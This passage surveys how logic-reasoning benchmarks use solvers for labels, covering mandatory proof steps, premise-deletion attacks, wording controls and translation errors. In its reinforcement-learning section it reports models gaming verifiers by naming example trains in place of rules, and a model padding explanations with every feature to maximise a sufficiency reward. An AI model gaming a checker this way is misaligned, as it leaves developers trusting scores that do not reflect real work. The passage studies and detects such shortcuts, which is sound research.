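Whether a step is mandatory, meaning that every proof contains it, depends on which inference rules are available. Suppose the premises are a, a → b and b → c, and the goal is c. With only modus ponens, which goes from p and p → q to q, the one proof derives b and then c, so both steps are mandatory. Adding hypothetical syllogism, which goes from p → q and q → r to p → r, allows a second proof that derives a → c and then applies it to a. The first proof derives c from b and b → c, while the second derives it from a and a → c, so the two proofs have no step in common. The problem now has no mandatory steps, although each proof still has two steps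 and uses all three premises.

Juran and colleagues give a longer example, with the premises a, a → b, b → c, c → d, d → e and e → f, and the goal f. With modus ponens alone, there is only one proof, so all five of its steps are mandatory. If hypothetical syllogism is also allowed, neighbouring premises can be combined in any order, which gives 42 proofs, one for each way to bracket six items in a row. Each proof has five steps and uses every premise, but no step occurs in all 42.

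They applied this test to several datasets. ZebraLogic consists of grid puzzles in which the solver fills in cells by combining clues.

| Dataset | Stated depth | Steps in the smallest proof | Mandatory steps | Problems with no mandatory step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter, depth 5 | 5 | 5.05 | 4.74 | 0.7% |
| FLD×2, depth 5 | 5 | 3.08 | 2.08 | 18% |
| ZebraLogic, single cells | None | At most 3.48 | 0.84 | 71% |

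The figures are averages. Nearly all the steps in ProofWriter's stated depth are unavoidable. FLD×2 counts applying a general rule to a particular individual as a separate step, and Juran and colleagues do not. This explains some of the difference between FLD×2's stated depth and its number of mandatory steps, but without those steps the stated depth would still be 4.35, about twice the mandatory number.

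In ZebraLogic, every clue is needed to solve the whole puzzle, but most single cells can be deduced in several ways. These deductions nearly always start from the same clues, so a model usually can't ignore a clue. It can still get a cell right without working through most of the interactions that make the puzzle hard.

A simpler audit uses only a solver, with no choice of inference rules, to check which premises are necessary. ProverQA supplies a chain of reasoning with each problem. The premises in the chain are always enough to give the answer, but a smaller set is also enough in 8% of the easy problems, 30% of the medium ones and 54% of the hard ones. The chains therefore overstate how much reasoning a problem needs, most often in the hard problems.

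If an attack deletes a premise but another proof survives, the right answer is still True. A model that answers True may have found the other proof or may have overlooked the deletion, and the label doesn't show which. A deletion that breaks every proof is a better test because the right answer is no longer True, so a model that overlooks the deletion will be wrong.

### How much the step counts mean

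Juran and colleagues prove that adding inference rules can make a mandatory step avoidable but never the reverse, because every old proof remains valid. Their finding that many of FLD×2's steps are avoidable therefore holds for any larger set of rules. Their finding that ProofWriter's steps are mandatory holds only for the rules they chose, and a reasoner that takes bigger steps would need fewer of them. When they merged some pairs of steps into one, the average count in a set of their own problems fell from 11.1 to 8.7, although the ranking of the problems hardly changed. Their rules also exclude proofs that make temporary assumptions, which is the main reason they could not analyse 35% of FLD×2's depth-5 problems.

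The counts describe proofs, not what goes on in a model. A model can skip all the mandatory steps and guess, and with two possible labels it will often be right. To see whether the counts predict errors, Juran and colleagues generated problems in which every planted step is mandatory. Accuracy on those whose answer was True or False was:

| Mandatory steps | 1–3 | 4–7 | 8–12 | 13 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
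| gpt-oss-120b, low reasoning effort | 89% | 40% | 13% | 10% |
| gpt-oss-120b, high reasoning effort | 90% | 45% | 22% | 13% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 100% | 100% | 99% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

When gpt-oss-120b failed, it usually answered that the premises didn't settle the question. In the errors the researchers traced by hand, the premise it described as missing was in the text. The other two models had little or no trouble, even with 20 mandatory steps.

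Juran and colleagues compared two training sets with the same planted depth, one averaging 2.5 mandatory steps and the other 5.8. At first, the set with more mandatory steps seemed to improve accuracy by 11 points on one test. Most of that gain came from a statistical feature, because the deeper proofs of False answers more often involved a negated query. Once both sets had the same proportion of negated queries, there was no reliable difference in accuracy on any of the eight tests.

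A small model trained only on deep problems answered "neutral", the label used for Unknown, on half of the FLD×2 problems that do have a proof. Adding problems with short proofs prevented this. The best training sets combined several depths and kinds of problem, and their advantage came mainly from the mixture. The models in these experiments had at most eight billion parameters and were mostly trained to output only a label.

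After the researchers removed a mandatory premise, the models often still answered that the conclusion followed, a problem that LAVA's deletions also exposed and that no mixture solved. The researchers tested one set of models on groups of three problems: an original, the same problem without a mandatory premise, and the original with its conclusion negated. The best model got all three right in only about a third of the groups. Every problem had a correct label, but the researchers had to compare a model's answers across a group to see whether they depended on the premise.

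### Wrong answers on unfamiliar input

Besides changing a problem's logic, an edit may change its length or arrange its sentences in a way the model has rarely seen. A wrong answer may therefore come from unfamiliar input rather than bad reasoning, which is why Gaskell and colleagues limited LAVA's edits.

One certified failure is enough to refute the claim that a model applies the rules of logic correctly to every problem of a given type, however odd the problem looks. Zhang and colleagues argue along these lines, since the correct reasoning is the same however the problems are sampled. But showing that a model is bad at something in particular, such as noticing a missing premise, requires ruling out other explanations for the failure.

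One control is to make edits that change the wording but not the logic. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026) did this with mathematics problems, for example by substituting names and changing the format of numbers. Three open models changed their answers on 29% to 45% of the problems. Failures after a logical edit may therefore be partly due to the new wording. For example, if logical edits make a model fail on 40% of problems and wording edits of the same size make it fail on 30%, only about 10 percentage points can be attributed to the change in logic.

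Sometimes wording accounts for the whole drop in accuracy. Blocksworld is a planning task about stacking blocks, and Mystery Blocksworld is the same task with the words replaced. Juran and colleagues confirmed that the two versions have plans of the same length and require the same number of unavoidable actions. Language models from before OpenAI's o1, a 2024 reasoning model, scored as high as 62.6% on Blocksworld but under 5% on Mystery Blocksworld. Since the second version requires no extra reasoning, the drop shows that the models' planning ability depended heavily on familiar words. Many people would call that a weakness in reasoning too.

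Another control tests whether the model understood the instructions. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) gave models familiar tasks under unusual conditions, such as arithmetic in base 9, along with a much easier question about the same condition, such as which number comes after a given one. If a model gets the easy question right and the main task wrong, misunderstanding the condition is less likely to be the cause. A closed-world logic test could include a similar check by stating only that Bob is big and asking whether Bob is kind. A model that answers "unknown" instead of "false" isn't applying the closed-world convention, and its other errors may have the same cause.

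Researchers should also check that the model didn't reach its context or output limit before finishing its answer. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) reports separately the trials in which a model exceeded either limit, so that they don't count as logical errors. This check matters more for attacks that lengthen proofs, because a longer proof may need a longer answer.

Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, propose a control that uses training. They train the model on a small number of the difficult examples, sometimes only 100, and then test it again on both the original and the difficult sets:

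| Result of the extra training | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The model does well on both sets | The original training data lacked variety |
| Performance stays the same on both sets | The model has a weakness that a little exposure doesn't fix |
| The model does worse on the original set | The two sets conflict, for example because their labels follow different patterns |

In one test, appending "and true is true" to hypotheses lowered the accuracy of two inference models. For one of them, 100 training examples closed more than 90% of the gap in accuracy, which suggests that the model had just never seen such sentences. But extra training hardly helped with spelling errors.

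RoBERTa-large's errors on LAVA's edited problems seem to come from a lack of variety in its training data, because retraining removed most of them without lowering its accuracy on the original problems. However, Gaskell and colleagues edited the full training set rather than a small sample, so the model may have learned something new instead of getting used to the format.

The method can also mislead. On a set of numerical problems, training on 100 examples closed the whole gap for one of the models that Liu and colleagues tested. A model is unlikely to learn arithmetic from so few examples, and three simple rules scored over 80% on the set. One rule relied on the fact that most problems with "more than" or "less than" in the hypothesis had the label neutral. The extra training had probably taught the model a statistical feature of the set.

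### When the label becomes a reward

Solver-verified labels are also popular for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks a model's answers and the correct ones earn a reward. If what the program checks differs from what the developers want, this training can reward the model for exploiting the difference, even if the program never makes a mistake.

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, studied tasks that ask for a general rule. The model receives descriptions of some trains and has to write a logic program that explains why some go east and others go west. Suppose train0 has a red car and goes east, while train1 has a blue car and goes west. A good answer is that a train goes east if it has a red car:

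eastbound(T) ← has_car(T, C), car_color(C, red)

The checking program runs the model's answer and compares its output with the examples. A model can pass by writing "eastbound(train0)", which lists the answer without giving a rule. The program correctly reports that this fits the examples, but it doesn't check whether it is a rule.

Helff and colleagues catch this by renaming. They change train0 to t1, car0 to c1 and so on, keep the colours and other properties, and check the same answer again. A rule about red cars still works, whereas an answer that names train0 does not. They count an answer as a shortcut if it passes on the original names and fails on the new ones. On the 250 hardest tasks, the results were:

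| Model | Solved with a real rule | Shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 1 |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning effort | 44% | 59 |
| GPT-5 mini, low reasoning effort | 8% | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 184 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 2% | 7 |
| OLMo-3 32B | 2% | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 0 |

Some shortcuts were harder to spot because they looked like rules. In one answer by GPT-5, a train goes east if it has car0_1 or any of the other cars listed by name.

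Helff and colleagues attribute the shortcuts to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, since none of the models without such training used them. This comparison is only suggestive, because OpenAI's training methods are not public and the OLMo-3 models had this training but used no shortcuts. A controlled experiment provides better evidence. They trained two copies of a seven-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model on these tasks, rewarding one for passing the original check and the other for passing the renamed one. After about 250 steps, the model trained on the original check began to use shortcuts. By step 500, its score on that check was about 3.5 points higher than on the renamed one, out of a maximum of 10. The other model's scores on the two checks stayed close throughout.

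A model could still pass the renamed check without giving a general rule if it described each eastbound train by its full list of properties instead of its name. Testing the answer on new trains would catch many such cases.

An ordinary solver-verified label leaves even more unchecked in a True-or-False problem, because the model gives only one word. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, measured how little such a check shows about a model's reasons. They used programs that allow or block requests according to ten features, such as the tool and the user's role. These features have 124,416 possible combinations, few enough for a computer to work out exactly which features were responsible for each decision.

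Suppose a program blocks a request because it contains a password and is going to an outside address. One explanation cites those two features, and another cites the user's role. Both give the decision "block", so a check that compares only the decision scores them equally. Arunkumar and colleagues measured this with pairs of explanations of different quality. They define selection error as the probability that a check scores the worse explanation higher, with a tie counting as half. The decision-only check had a selection error of 0.504, which is no better than chance.

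They then trained a four-billion-parameter model with different rewards and scored its explanations with the exact method. Before training, the model scored 0.731 on held-out problems. Rewarding it for citing exactly the right features raised this to an average of 0.871. Rewarding it only for correct decisions left it at 0.714, about where it started. The model already got nearly every decision right, so in 137 of the 150 training steps all its attempts earned the same reward and it had nothing to learn from.

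Checking a model's reasons can make its explanations worse if the check is too easy to satisfy. One reward measured whether the cited features were sufficient to determine the decision. The model learned to cite almost everything, since adding features never makes a list less sufficient. The reward rose to 0.940 while the true quality of the explanations fell to 0.667. This reward also made explanations worse in all ten further runs with other models and settings, though by less than in the original experiment and not always by a statistically significant amount. All of these experiments used small models and a narrow kind of task.

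The same approach could work for logic problems, where a solver can check the premises a model cites as well as its answer. Juran and colleagues trained small models to write proofs, then checked whether the cited premises were sufficient and whether any could be left out. The second check penalizes models for citing everything. Models trained on problems whose planted steps were all mandatory gave a correct answer with no unnecessary premises 52% of the time, compared with 29% for models trained on ordinary planted problems. The researchers did not check the steps between the premises and the answer, so a model could cite the right premises and combine them wrongly.

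## When a language model writes the problem text

A fixed template turns a formula into the same sentence every time, so a program can always recover the formula from the sentence. *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (Es-sebbani, Marquer and colleagues, 2026) uses six sets of templates for formulas whose clauses join two literals with "or". In one set, each variable stands for a person, who is on the Red team if the variable is true and on the Blue team if it is false. The clause ¬a ∨ b then reads "either Ann is on the Blue team or Bob is on the Red team". This wording can mislead, because a reader may think "either … or" rules out both being true, which the clause allows. But the fault is the same in every problem, so changing one line of code repairs it.

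Templates produce repetitive text, and models trained only on RuleTaker's few sentence patterns did much worse on paraphrases. A language model can write the same formula in many ways and set it in a story, but it can also drop a "not" or swap a condition and its conclusion. The solver's label carries over to the text only if the rendering is faithful, that is, if it keeps the formula's meaning.

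Es-sebbani and colleagues also had a language model write each clause as a short paragraph of a spy, heist or detective story. A model then read the paragraph, picked out the two characters and decided whether each statement was positive or negative. If the result didn't match the original clause, the writing model tried again, up to three times. If it still didn't match, the researchers used a template instead. Of the clauses, 95.4% passed the check at the first attempt and 3.3% ended up with the template.

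These figures measure agreement between two model outputs, and the check as described doesn't cover how the paragraph joins the two statements. A story that says both statements are true, or that exactly one is, mentions the same characters in the same way as a story that says at least one is true. If other clauses force both statements to be true, changing "at least one" to "exactly one" makes a satisfiable problem unsatisfiable.

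### ProverGen: a checked skeleton with model-written prose

Qi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Meet Symbolic Provers for Logical Reasoning Evaluation*, divide the work between a language model and the prover Prover9. Their system, ProverGen, builds each problem in three stages:

1. The language model writes a short background story from a random name and a keyword, such as "Sawyer" and "elegant".
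2. A program builds the logic backwards from the conclusion. If the conclusion is f₃, it might sample the rule (f₁ ∧ f₂) → f₃, use Prover9 to work out truth values for f₁ and f₂, and then sample rules for those in turn. It also adds distracting facts and rules.
3. The language model replaces the placeholders with predicates that suit the story, such as "poet" and "musician", and writes each formula as a sentence.

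For each rule, the language model writes one version about everyone and one about the story's main character. It keeps the general version only if that version agrees with common sense. "Everyone is either a musician or a poet, but not both" does not, so the problem includes only the version about Sawyer, the main character.

Qi and colleagues used Llama3.1-70B to produce ProverQA, a set of 1,500 problems that need from one to nine reasoning steps, though the audit of its reasoning chains showed that some of those steps are unnecessary. Training on model-written problems seems to help with human-written ones. Llama3.1-8B's score on the human-written dataset FOLIO rose from 63.6% to 68.6% after training on ProverGen's problems, but fell to 50.0% after training on ProofWriter. The two training sets also differ in their logic, so the wording may account for only part of the difference in scores.

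Prover9 checks every finished set of formulas, including the distractions. The check on the sentences is much weaker, since it looks only for the right names and predicates. For poet(Sawyer), it confirms that the sentence contains "Sawyer" and "poet", so "Sawyer is not a poet" would also pass. Qi and colleagues then read 60 problems, found no translation errors, and put the likely error rate below 2%. That is optimistic, because if the true rate were 2%, about 30% of 60-problem samples would contain no errors. Even a rate of nearly 5% is compatible with the result at the 95% confidence level.

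The printed examples contain errors. In one problem, the premises state that Buster is obedient and that he is "either obedient or playful, but not necessarily both". The official proof concludes that he is not playful. Since he is playful or loving, he must then be loving, and the label is True. But "not necessarily both" allows both, so Buster could be obedient, playful and not loving, and the correct label for the text is Uncertain. The proof also applies a rule about "all dogs" to Buster, although no sentence states that he is a dog.

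A second example, about Paola, served as a demonstration in the prompts for the models under test. Its premises imply that she has practical skills, and another premise rules out having both practical and mathematical skills. The text also describes her as skilled in mathematics or artistically inclined, "but surprisingly, she is actually both", which contradicts the other premises. The proof treats that sentence as an ordinary "or", so the original formula was probably consistent and the language model added the "both" clause when it wrote the text.

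The choice of predicates can also lead to wrong labels. *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (2026) prints a ProverQA problem with the fact that Brecken has experienced heartbreak and a rule that either he has or he never has, but not both. The query is that he never has, and the label is False. That label is correct, and a reader can reach it without the rule because "never" already excludes "has", but the solver needs the rule because it treats the two predicates as unrelated symbols. If an attacker deletes the rule, the solver's label becomes Uncertain, while the right answer to the text is still False. A model that correctly answers False would then be counted as fooled.

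Errors like these may lower scores on ProverQA. *Prove What You Can* (Canoğlu and Qara, 2026) tested five recent models on 210 of its hardest problems. With step-by-step reasoning, the models averaged 65%, compared with 99.5% on the template-based dataset PrOntoQA. The paper also reports that language models answer "uncertain" too often on logic problems. "Uncertain" is the right answer to the Buster problem as worded, so some of the excess could come from the wording. The ProverQA problems are also harder, and separating the effect of wording from that of difficulty would require rendering the same formulas with templates.

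### SATBench: from formula to story and back

*SATBench* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2025) generates puzzles about whether all the conditions in a list can hold at once. It samples a formula, and GPT-4o invents a story and assigns each variable a meaning. In one story, x(0,0) stands for "Alice performs in jazz" and x(2,1) for "Carol performs in rock". GPT-4o then writes each clause as a condition. The prompt for the target model states that the story adds no rules and that all the choices are independent, which keeps the model from assuming, say, that nobody can perform in both genres.

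Each puzzle goes through two automatic checks. First, GPT-4o compares the conditions with the clauses and looks for anything missing or added. Second, a language model translates the conditions back into a formula, and a SAT solver determines whether that formula is satisfiable. If the result differs from the result for the original formula, Wei and colleagues discard the puzzle. They don't report how many they discarded.

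They also reviewed 100 of the resulting puzzles by hand. All the stories and variable meanings were correct, as were 97% of the clause translations. The incorrect translations had therefore passed both automatic checks. One error was in the translation of ¬p ∨ q, where p stands for "Dr. Brown is on project 0" and q for "Dr. Brown is on project 1". The clause means that if Brown is on project 0, Brown is also on project 1. GPT-4o wrote that if Brown is *not* on project 0, Brown is on project 1, which is p ∨ q.

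### Why comparing satisfiability is not enough

To see how such an error gets through, suppose the puzzle is (¬p ∨ q) ∧ p. GPT-4o makes the same mistake, dropping the negation, so the text expresses (p ∨ q) ∧ p, and the back-translation reproduces this exactly.

| p | q | Original formula | Formula from the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | Satisfied | Satisfied |
| true | false | Not satisfied | Satisfied |
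| false | true | Not satisfied | Not satisfied |
| false | false | Not satisfied | Not satisfied |

Both formulas are satisfiable, so the puzzle passes. Its label is correct, because the question is only whether some assignment works. If an attacker then adds the condition "Dr. Brown is not on project 1" to both the formula and the text, no assignment satisfies the edited formula, so the solver labels the puzzle "unsatisfiable". But the conditions in the text can still all hold if Brown is only on project 0, so the label is wrong. The mistranslation caused this error, even though it had not affected the original label and the attacker made the edit correctly.

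A stricter check uses the solver to test whether the two formulas are equivalent, meaning they agree under every assignment. Here they disagree when p is true and q is false. But all unsatisfiable formulas are equivalent, so for an unsatisfiable puzzle this check is no stricter than comparing satisfiability. Comparing the clauses one at a time avoids the problem, since ¬p ∨ q and p ∨ q differ whatever the rest of the puzzle contains.

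### When two translations share a mistake

Even a clause-by-clause comparison depends on the back-translation. If the translator corrects the sentence about Dr. Brown instead of translating it as written, it returns the original clause and the comparison doesn't detect the error.

Karia, Bramblett and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous Evaluation of LLMs for Truth Maintenance and Reasoning Tasks*, estimate how often this happens. They have a model turn a formula into English, clear its context, have it turn the English back into a formula, and test the two formulas for equivalence. Let p_I be the probability that the English is right and p_A the probability that the model formalises it correctly. Let p_H be the probability that a wrong formalisation of wrong English happens to restore the original formula. The probability of missing an error is then

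(1 − p_I)(1 − p_A) p_H

Suppose each translation is wrong 5% of the time and, when both are wrong, the errors cancel out one time in ten. The check then misses an error in one case out of 4,000.

This estimate assumes the two mistakes are unrelated, which is doubtful when one model makes both. A model that writes "or" for an exclusive "or" may well interpret its own "or" as exclusive. If 5% of the renderings are wrong and the same tendency cancels half of those errors when the model translates the text back, the check misses errors in 2.5% of cases, a hundred times the estimate. Using a different model to translate the text back should help, but only if it doesn't tend to make the same mistakes.

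Clark and Katz (2026), in *FOL-Proof*, raised the same objection and measured how well several checks work. They took sentences paired with correct formulas and made copies of the formulas with one deliberate error each, such as a reversed implication or a missing negation. A good check accepts the correct formulas and rejects the altered ones. LongFaithCheck is their own set of long sentences with seven to ten predicates each.

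| Check | ProofWriter: accepted correct / rejected altered | PrOntoQA | LongFaithCheck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking Qwen2.5-7B whether they match | 80% / 98% | 95% / 98% | 99% / 50% |
| Formula to English and back | 90% / 22% | 94% / 16% | 1% / 99% |
| FOL-Proof | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |

The round trip did poorly because it started from the formula under test and never used the original sentence, so a model that translated well would reproduce a wrong formula. SATBench's back-translation avoids this by starting from the text that the target model will read. The models in these tests were small, and a stronger judge would probably do better on long sentences.

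FOL-Proof replaces the language model with a hand-built English grammar. The grammar derives the possible readings of a sentence, a program converts them to formulas, and Z3 tests whether the proposed formula is equivalent to any of them. If the analysis is incomplete, FOL-Proof gives no verdict, which happened for 22% of ProofWriter's correct formulas. It also needs separate conversion rules for each dataset, so it suits short, regular sentences better than stories.

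The grammar also allows "Some A is not P" to mean that no A is P, a reading people wouldn't normally choose, and FOL-Proof approved five formulas with that meaning. An approved formula therefore matches one grammatical reading of the sentence, but a target model or a human reader may adopt a different one.

### Editing the formula and rewriting one sentence

An attacker can limit the new text by having the language model rewrite only the sentence whose formula changed. Thatikonda, Buntine and Shareghi (2026) do this in *Beyond Surface Forms* with three existing datasets: FOLIO; Logical Deduction, a set of ordering puzzles; and AR-LSAT, which comes from law school admission tests. FOLIO includes formulas, and they corrected about 10% of these by hand. For the other two datasets, language models translated the problems into formal notation.

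Their program edits the logical operators:

- In FOLIO, it changes "or" to "and", swaps inclusive and exclusive "or", or removes a "not".
- In AR-LSAT, it can also change "and" to "or".
- In the ordering puzzles, it swaps "less than" with "greater than", or "equal" with "not equal".

A solver then computes the answer to the edited problem. In one experiment, the program went through the premises in order and kept each edit that left the answer unchanged, so the edits accumulated. In another, it made one edit at a time and recorded the answer, whether or not it had changed.

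Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrote the sentences. It was given the new formula and the old sentence, and told to correct the sentence with as few changes as possible. For example, if the new formula puts the blue book on the other side of the yellow one, Gemini changes "to the right of" to "to the left of". Three annotators judged 90 of the rewritten sentences, 30 from each dataset, and accepted 89 by majority vote. The rejected sentence came from FOLIO, and the error arose because the original formula had misrepresented the original sentence.

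Gemma3-27B, reasoning step by step on FOLIO, scored 81.2% on the original problems and 82.1% after both one and two answer-preserving edits. These scores are limited evidence of stability because they cover all 117 problems, and a problem without a further edit keeps its original result. Only 68 problems had a first edit, and 26 had a second. Even if the model had failed all 26, the overall score could have fallen by at most 22 points.

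After one edit, the model's answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right on 11 of 68 problems (16%), and after two edits, on 7 of 26 (27%). The overall score rose by only one problem each time, so the model must have gained six problems and lost five after one edit, and gained four and lost three after two.

Neither rate is statistically significant by the paper's test, given the small numbers. Some changes may also be due to chance, since a model can answer the same question differently on two runs. Running the original problems again would show how many. Gemini 2.5 Flash had similar rates on FOLIO, 12% and 19%, but below 1% on the ordering puzzles.

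**Edits that change the answer.** With single edits, Gemma3-27B's accuracy on FOLIO fell from 80.0% to 56.7% when the right answer changed, a drop of 23 points. When the answer stayed the same, it rose by almost four. The other models followed a similar pattern:

| Model, on FOLIO | Accuracy change, same answer | Accuracy change, new answer | Gave the old answer after it changed |
|---|---|---|---|
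| Gemma3-1B | −5.6 | −27.3 | 36% |
| Gemma3-4B | +2.4 | −29.3 | 30% |
| Gemma3-12B | +5.9 | −16.0 | 29% |
| Gemma3-27B | +3.6 | −23.3 | 28% |
| Llama3-8B | +5.3 | −21.3 | 42% |
| Qwen3-4B | −0.1 | −22.7 | 16% |
| Phi-4-mini | −0.5 | −4.7 | 23% |

Thatikonda and colleagues suggest that the models rely partly on patterns associated with the original questions. They also point out that a new answer often requires quite different reasoning, which may be harder. This sample is also small, with 69 answer-changing edits to 50 problems.

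Errors in FOLIO's formulas are another possible cause, and they affect the two kinds of edit differently. Consider this problem:

- Only members vote.
- Ben is a member or a guest.
- Query: Ben votes.

The right answer to whether Ben votes is Unknown. Suppose the first formula wrongly states that all members vote. The solver still returns Unknown, because Ben may be just a guest, so the error stays hidden. Now the program changes "or" to "and", and Gemini faithfully writes "Ben is a member and a guest". The wrong formula now implies that Ben votes, so the new label is True, although the right answer according to the text is still Unknown. A model that correctly answers Unknown would count as wrong, and also as having kept the old answer.

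Such errors are common enough to matter, since *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) found that about 32% of FOLIO's original formulas are incorrect translations of their sentences. Thatikonda and colleagues acknowledge that errors may remain but expect little effect, partly because at least one model solves the rewritten questions correctly. This is weak evidence because if seven models guessed at random among three answers, at least one would match the recorded label 94% of the time, even if the label was wrong.

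The ordering puzzles help separate the explanations. Their formulas are simple, and the annotators accepted all 30 rewritten sentences, so wrong labels should be rarer than on FOLIO. Gemma3-27B still lost 13 points on the puzzles when the answer changed, which suggests part of its drop on FOLIO comes from real errors by the model. Qwen3-4B lost only 0.3 points on the puzzles but 22.7 on FOLIO. It can handle a changed answer, so its drop on FOLIO probably comes from harder reasoning, wrong labels or both.

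### How errors add up across sentences

Even a low error rate per sentence can produce many faulty problems. If each sentence is unfaithful with probability ε, independently of the others, the probability that all n sentences are faithful is (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error rate of 1% and 20 sentences, this is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%, so nearly one problem in five would contain at least one unfaithful sentence.

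Not all of those problems have a wrong label, because the answer may not depend on the wrong sentence. But an adversarial edit can make a previously irrelevant sentence matter, as it did for Dr. Brown and Ben. Errors may also be concentrated in fewer problems. If a model always mishandles a particular construction, its errors will fall mainly in the problems that use it, and more than 82% of problems will be entirely faithful.

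The calculation also shows why it matters whether an error rate counts puzzles or clauses. SATBench's 97% probably means that 97 of 100 puzzles had no translation errors, since the sample consisted of 100 puzzles. If it instead means that 97% of individual clauses were right, only about 53% of puzzles with 21 clauses, the average length, would be free of errors.

For 95% of 20-sentence problems to be entirely faithful, the error rate per sentence has to be below about 0.26%. Confirming this by hand would mean checking about 1,170 randomly chosen sentences and finding no errors, far more than the 90 sentences or 60 problems in the checks above. Rewriting only the edited sentences is safer. If each rewritten sentence has a 1% chance of error, both sentences are faithful 98% of the time after two edits, although the rest of the problem can still contain older errors.

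### How many apparent failures are wrong labels

Suppose that 2% of labels are wrong for the text as written, and that a model gives the right answer to 95% of problems. Assume also that there are two possible answers and that the model is no more or less accurate on the mislabelled problems. Out of 10,000 problems:

- 9,800 have correct labels, and the model gets 5% of them wrong, which is 490 real failures.
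- 200 have wrong labels, and the model gets 95% of them right, which counts as 190 failures.

Wrong labels therefore account for 190 of 680 apparent failures, or 28%. The share depends heavily on how good the model is:

| Model's true accuracy | Real failures | Failures due to wrong labels | Share due to wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1,960 | 160 | 8% |
| 95% | 490 | 190 | 28% |
| 99% | 98 | 198 | 67% |

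A dataset with labels accurate enough for testing weak models can thus be too inaccurate for testing strong ones. The model with 99% accuracy would appear to fail on 3% of problems, and two-thirds of those failures would be correct answers. These figures assume that model errors and label errors are unrelated. A trained attacker may learn to find mislabeled problems, which would raise the share of apparent failures that are correct answers.

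*UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) describes a system that translates syllogisms into formulas and solves them. The system made 21 apparent errors on the validation set. Ten were due to wrong labels, and only two were clear mistakes by the system. Most of the others came from disagreements about which rules of Aristotelian logic applied.

*Beyond Compilation* (2026) shows the same effect with an imperfect judge instead of a fixed set of labels. GPT-5.2 judged translations of mathematical statements into the proof language Lean. It rejected 64 translations from one system, and 53 of them were wrong. Of the 29 it rejected from Claude Opus 5.5, only 3 were wrong, and of the 25 from GPT-6 Astra, only 1 was. The newer models made fewer mistakes, but the judge kept rejecting good translations about as often as before.

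A strong model produces few failures to examine. In the 99% example, a person would read 296 problems instead of 10,000. Rendering the same formulas with a template can narrow these down further. If the model gets the template version right and the prose version wrong, the prose is the first thing to check.

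## When the problem starts as human-written text

When a problem starts as human-written text, someone has to translate the sentences into logic before a solver can label them. Researchers call this step formalisation. The text defines the problem, so if the formulas don't match it, the formulas are wrong, whereas when the formulas come first, a mismatch is an error in the text. If the translation is wrong, the solver may give a valid answer to a different problem.

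### How a translation goes wrong

The premises "All pilots are brave" and "Ann is a pilot" entail that Ann is brave and leave open whether Ben is. The table shows what a solver would conclude from nine faulty translations of these premises under the open-world assumption. Each translation differs from a correct one only in the way its row describes.

| Error | What the formulas mean | Ann is brave | Ben is brave |
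|---|---|---|---|
| None | All pilots are brave, and Ann is a pilot | True | Unknown |
| Wrong connective | Everyone is a pilot and brave | True | True |
| Wrong quantifier | Some pilot is brave | Unknown | Unknown |
| Wrong direction | All brave people are pilots | Unknown | Unknown |
| Wrong scope | If everyone is a pilot, then everyone is brave | Unknown | Unknown |
| Wrong negation | No pilot is brave | False | Unknown |
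| Dropped condition | Everyone is brave | True | True |
| Missing premise | Nothing about Ann being a pilot | Unknown | Unknown |
| Invented premise | Ben is a pilot too | True | True |
| Split predicate | Ann is a "pilot", and all "pilots" are brave | Unknown | Unknown |

Most of these categories come from a list in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026). *Instruct, Not Answer* (2026) describes the split predicate, where a model writes "like" in one formula and "likes" in another and the solver treats them as unrelated. *Reasoning without Gold Standards* (2026) adds errors of modality, such as translating "Pilots can retire early" as though all pilots do.

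In three of the nine rows, the label for Ann is still right. Someone who tested only that query would accept the translation, and a later edit could then make the label wrong, as it did with the mistranslated sentence about Dr. Brown.

A successful proof is no evidence of a good translation either. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives the example of a theorem that certain functions reach a maximum, meaning that some point exists where the function is at least as large as at every other point. Swapping the two quantifiers changes the claim to say that for every point, some point exists where the function is at least as large. This is trivially true because the two points can be the same. The proof assistant Lean accepts both versions, and both have proofs.

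### The audit of FOLIO and MALLS

*Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* measured how common such errors are in two widely used datasets. FOLIO consists of short stories, each made up of premises and followed by one or more conclusions. Its authors supplied a formula for every sentence and a label for every conclusion. MALLS has about 28,000 sentence-formula pairs. GPT-4 wrote the sentences as well as the formulas, but each formula is still meant to be a translation of its sentence.

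Two reviewers with training in logic went through FOLIO's validation set and the first 100 entries of the MALLS test set. Each checked half of the entries, then cross-checked the other's half. They disagreed on 9.1% of FOLIO entries and 7% of MALLS entries about whether the original formula was correct, and settled these cases by discussion. They found no errors in a control set of 213 formulas that instructors had already validated, which suggests they weren't just being strict.

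| | FOLIO | MALLS |
|---|---|---|
| Entries reviewed | 275 | 100 |
| Wrong formula | 117 (42.5%) | 42 (42%) |
| – invalid syntax | 29 | 3 |
| – wrong meaning | 88 | 39 |
| Ambiguous text | 49 (17.8%) | 51 (51%) |
| Ambiguous text and wrong formula | 37 | 19 |
| Wrong label | 17 of 202 (8.4%) | No labels |

The reviewers counted a text as ambiguous if it had several defensible translations that were not equivalent. One of the wrong MALLS formulas reverses the rule "A vacation is relaxing if it includes beautiful scenery and enjoyable activities" to mean that every relaxing vacation includes both.

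The error rates of 42.5% and 42% are similar but have different units. FOLIO's 275 entries consist of 73 whole stories, which average about six sentences each, and 202 single-sentence conclusions. A story counts as wrong if any of its sentences is wrong. If every wrong entry contained exactly one wrong sentence, 117 of roughly 640 sentences, or 18%, would be wrong.

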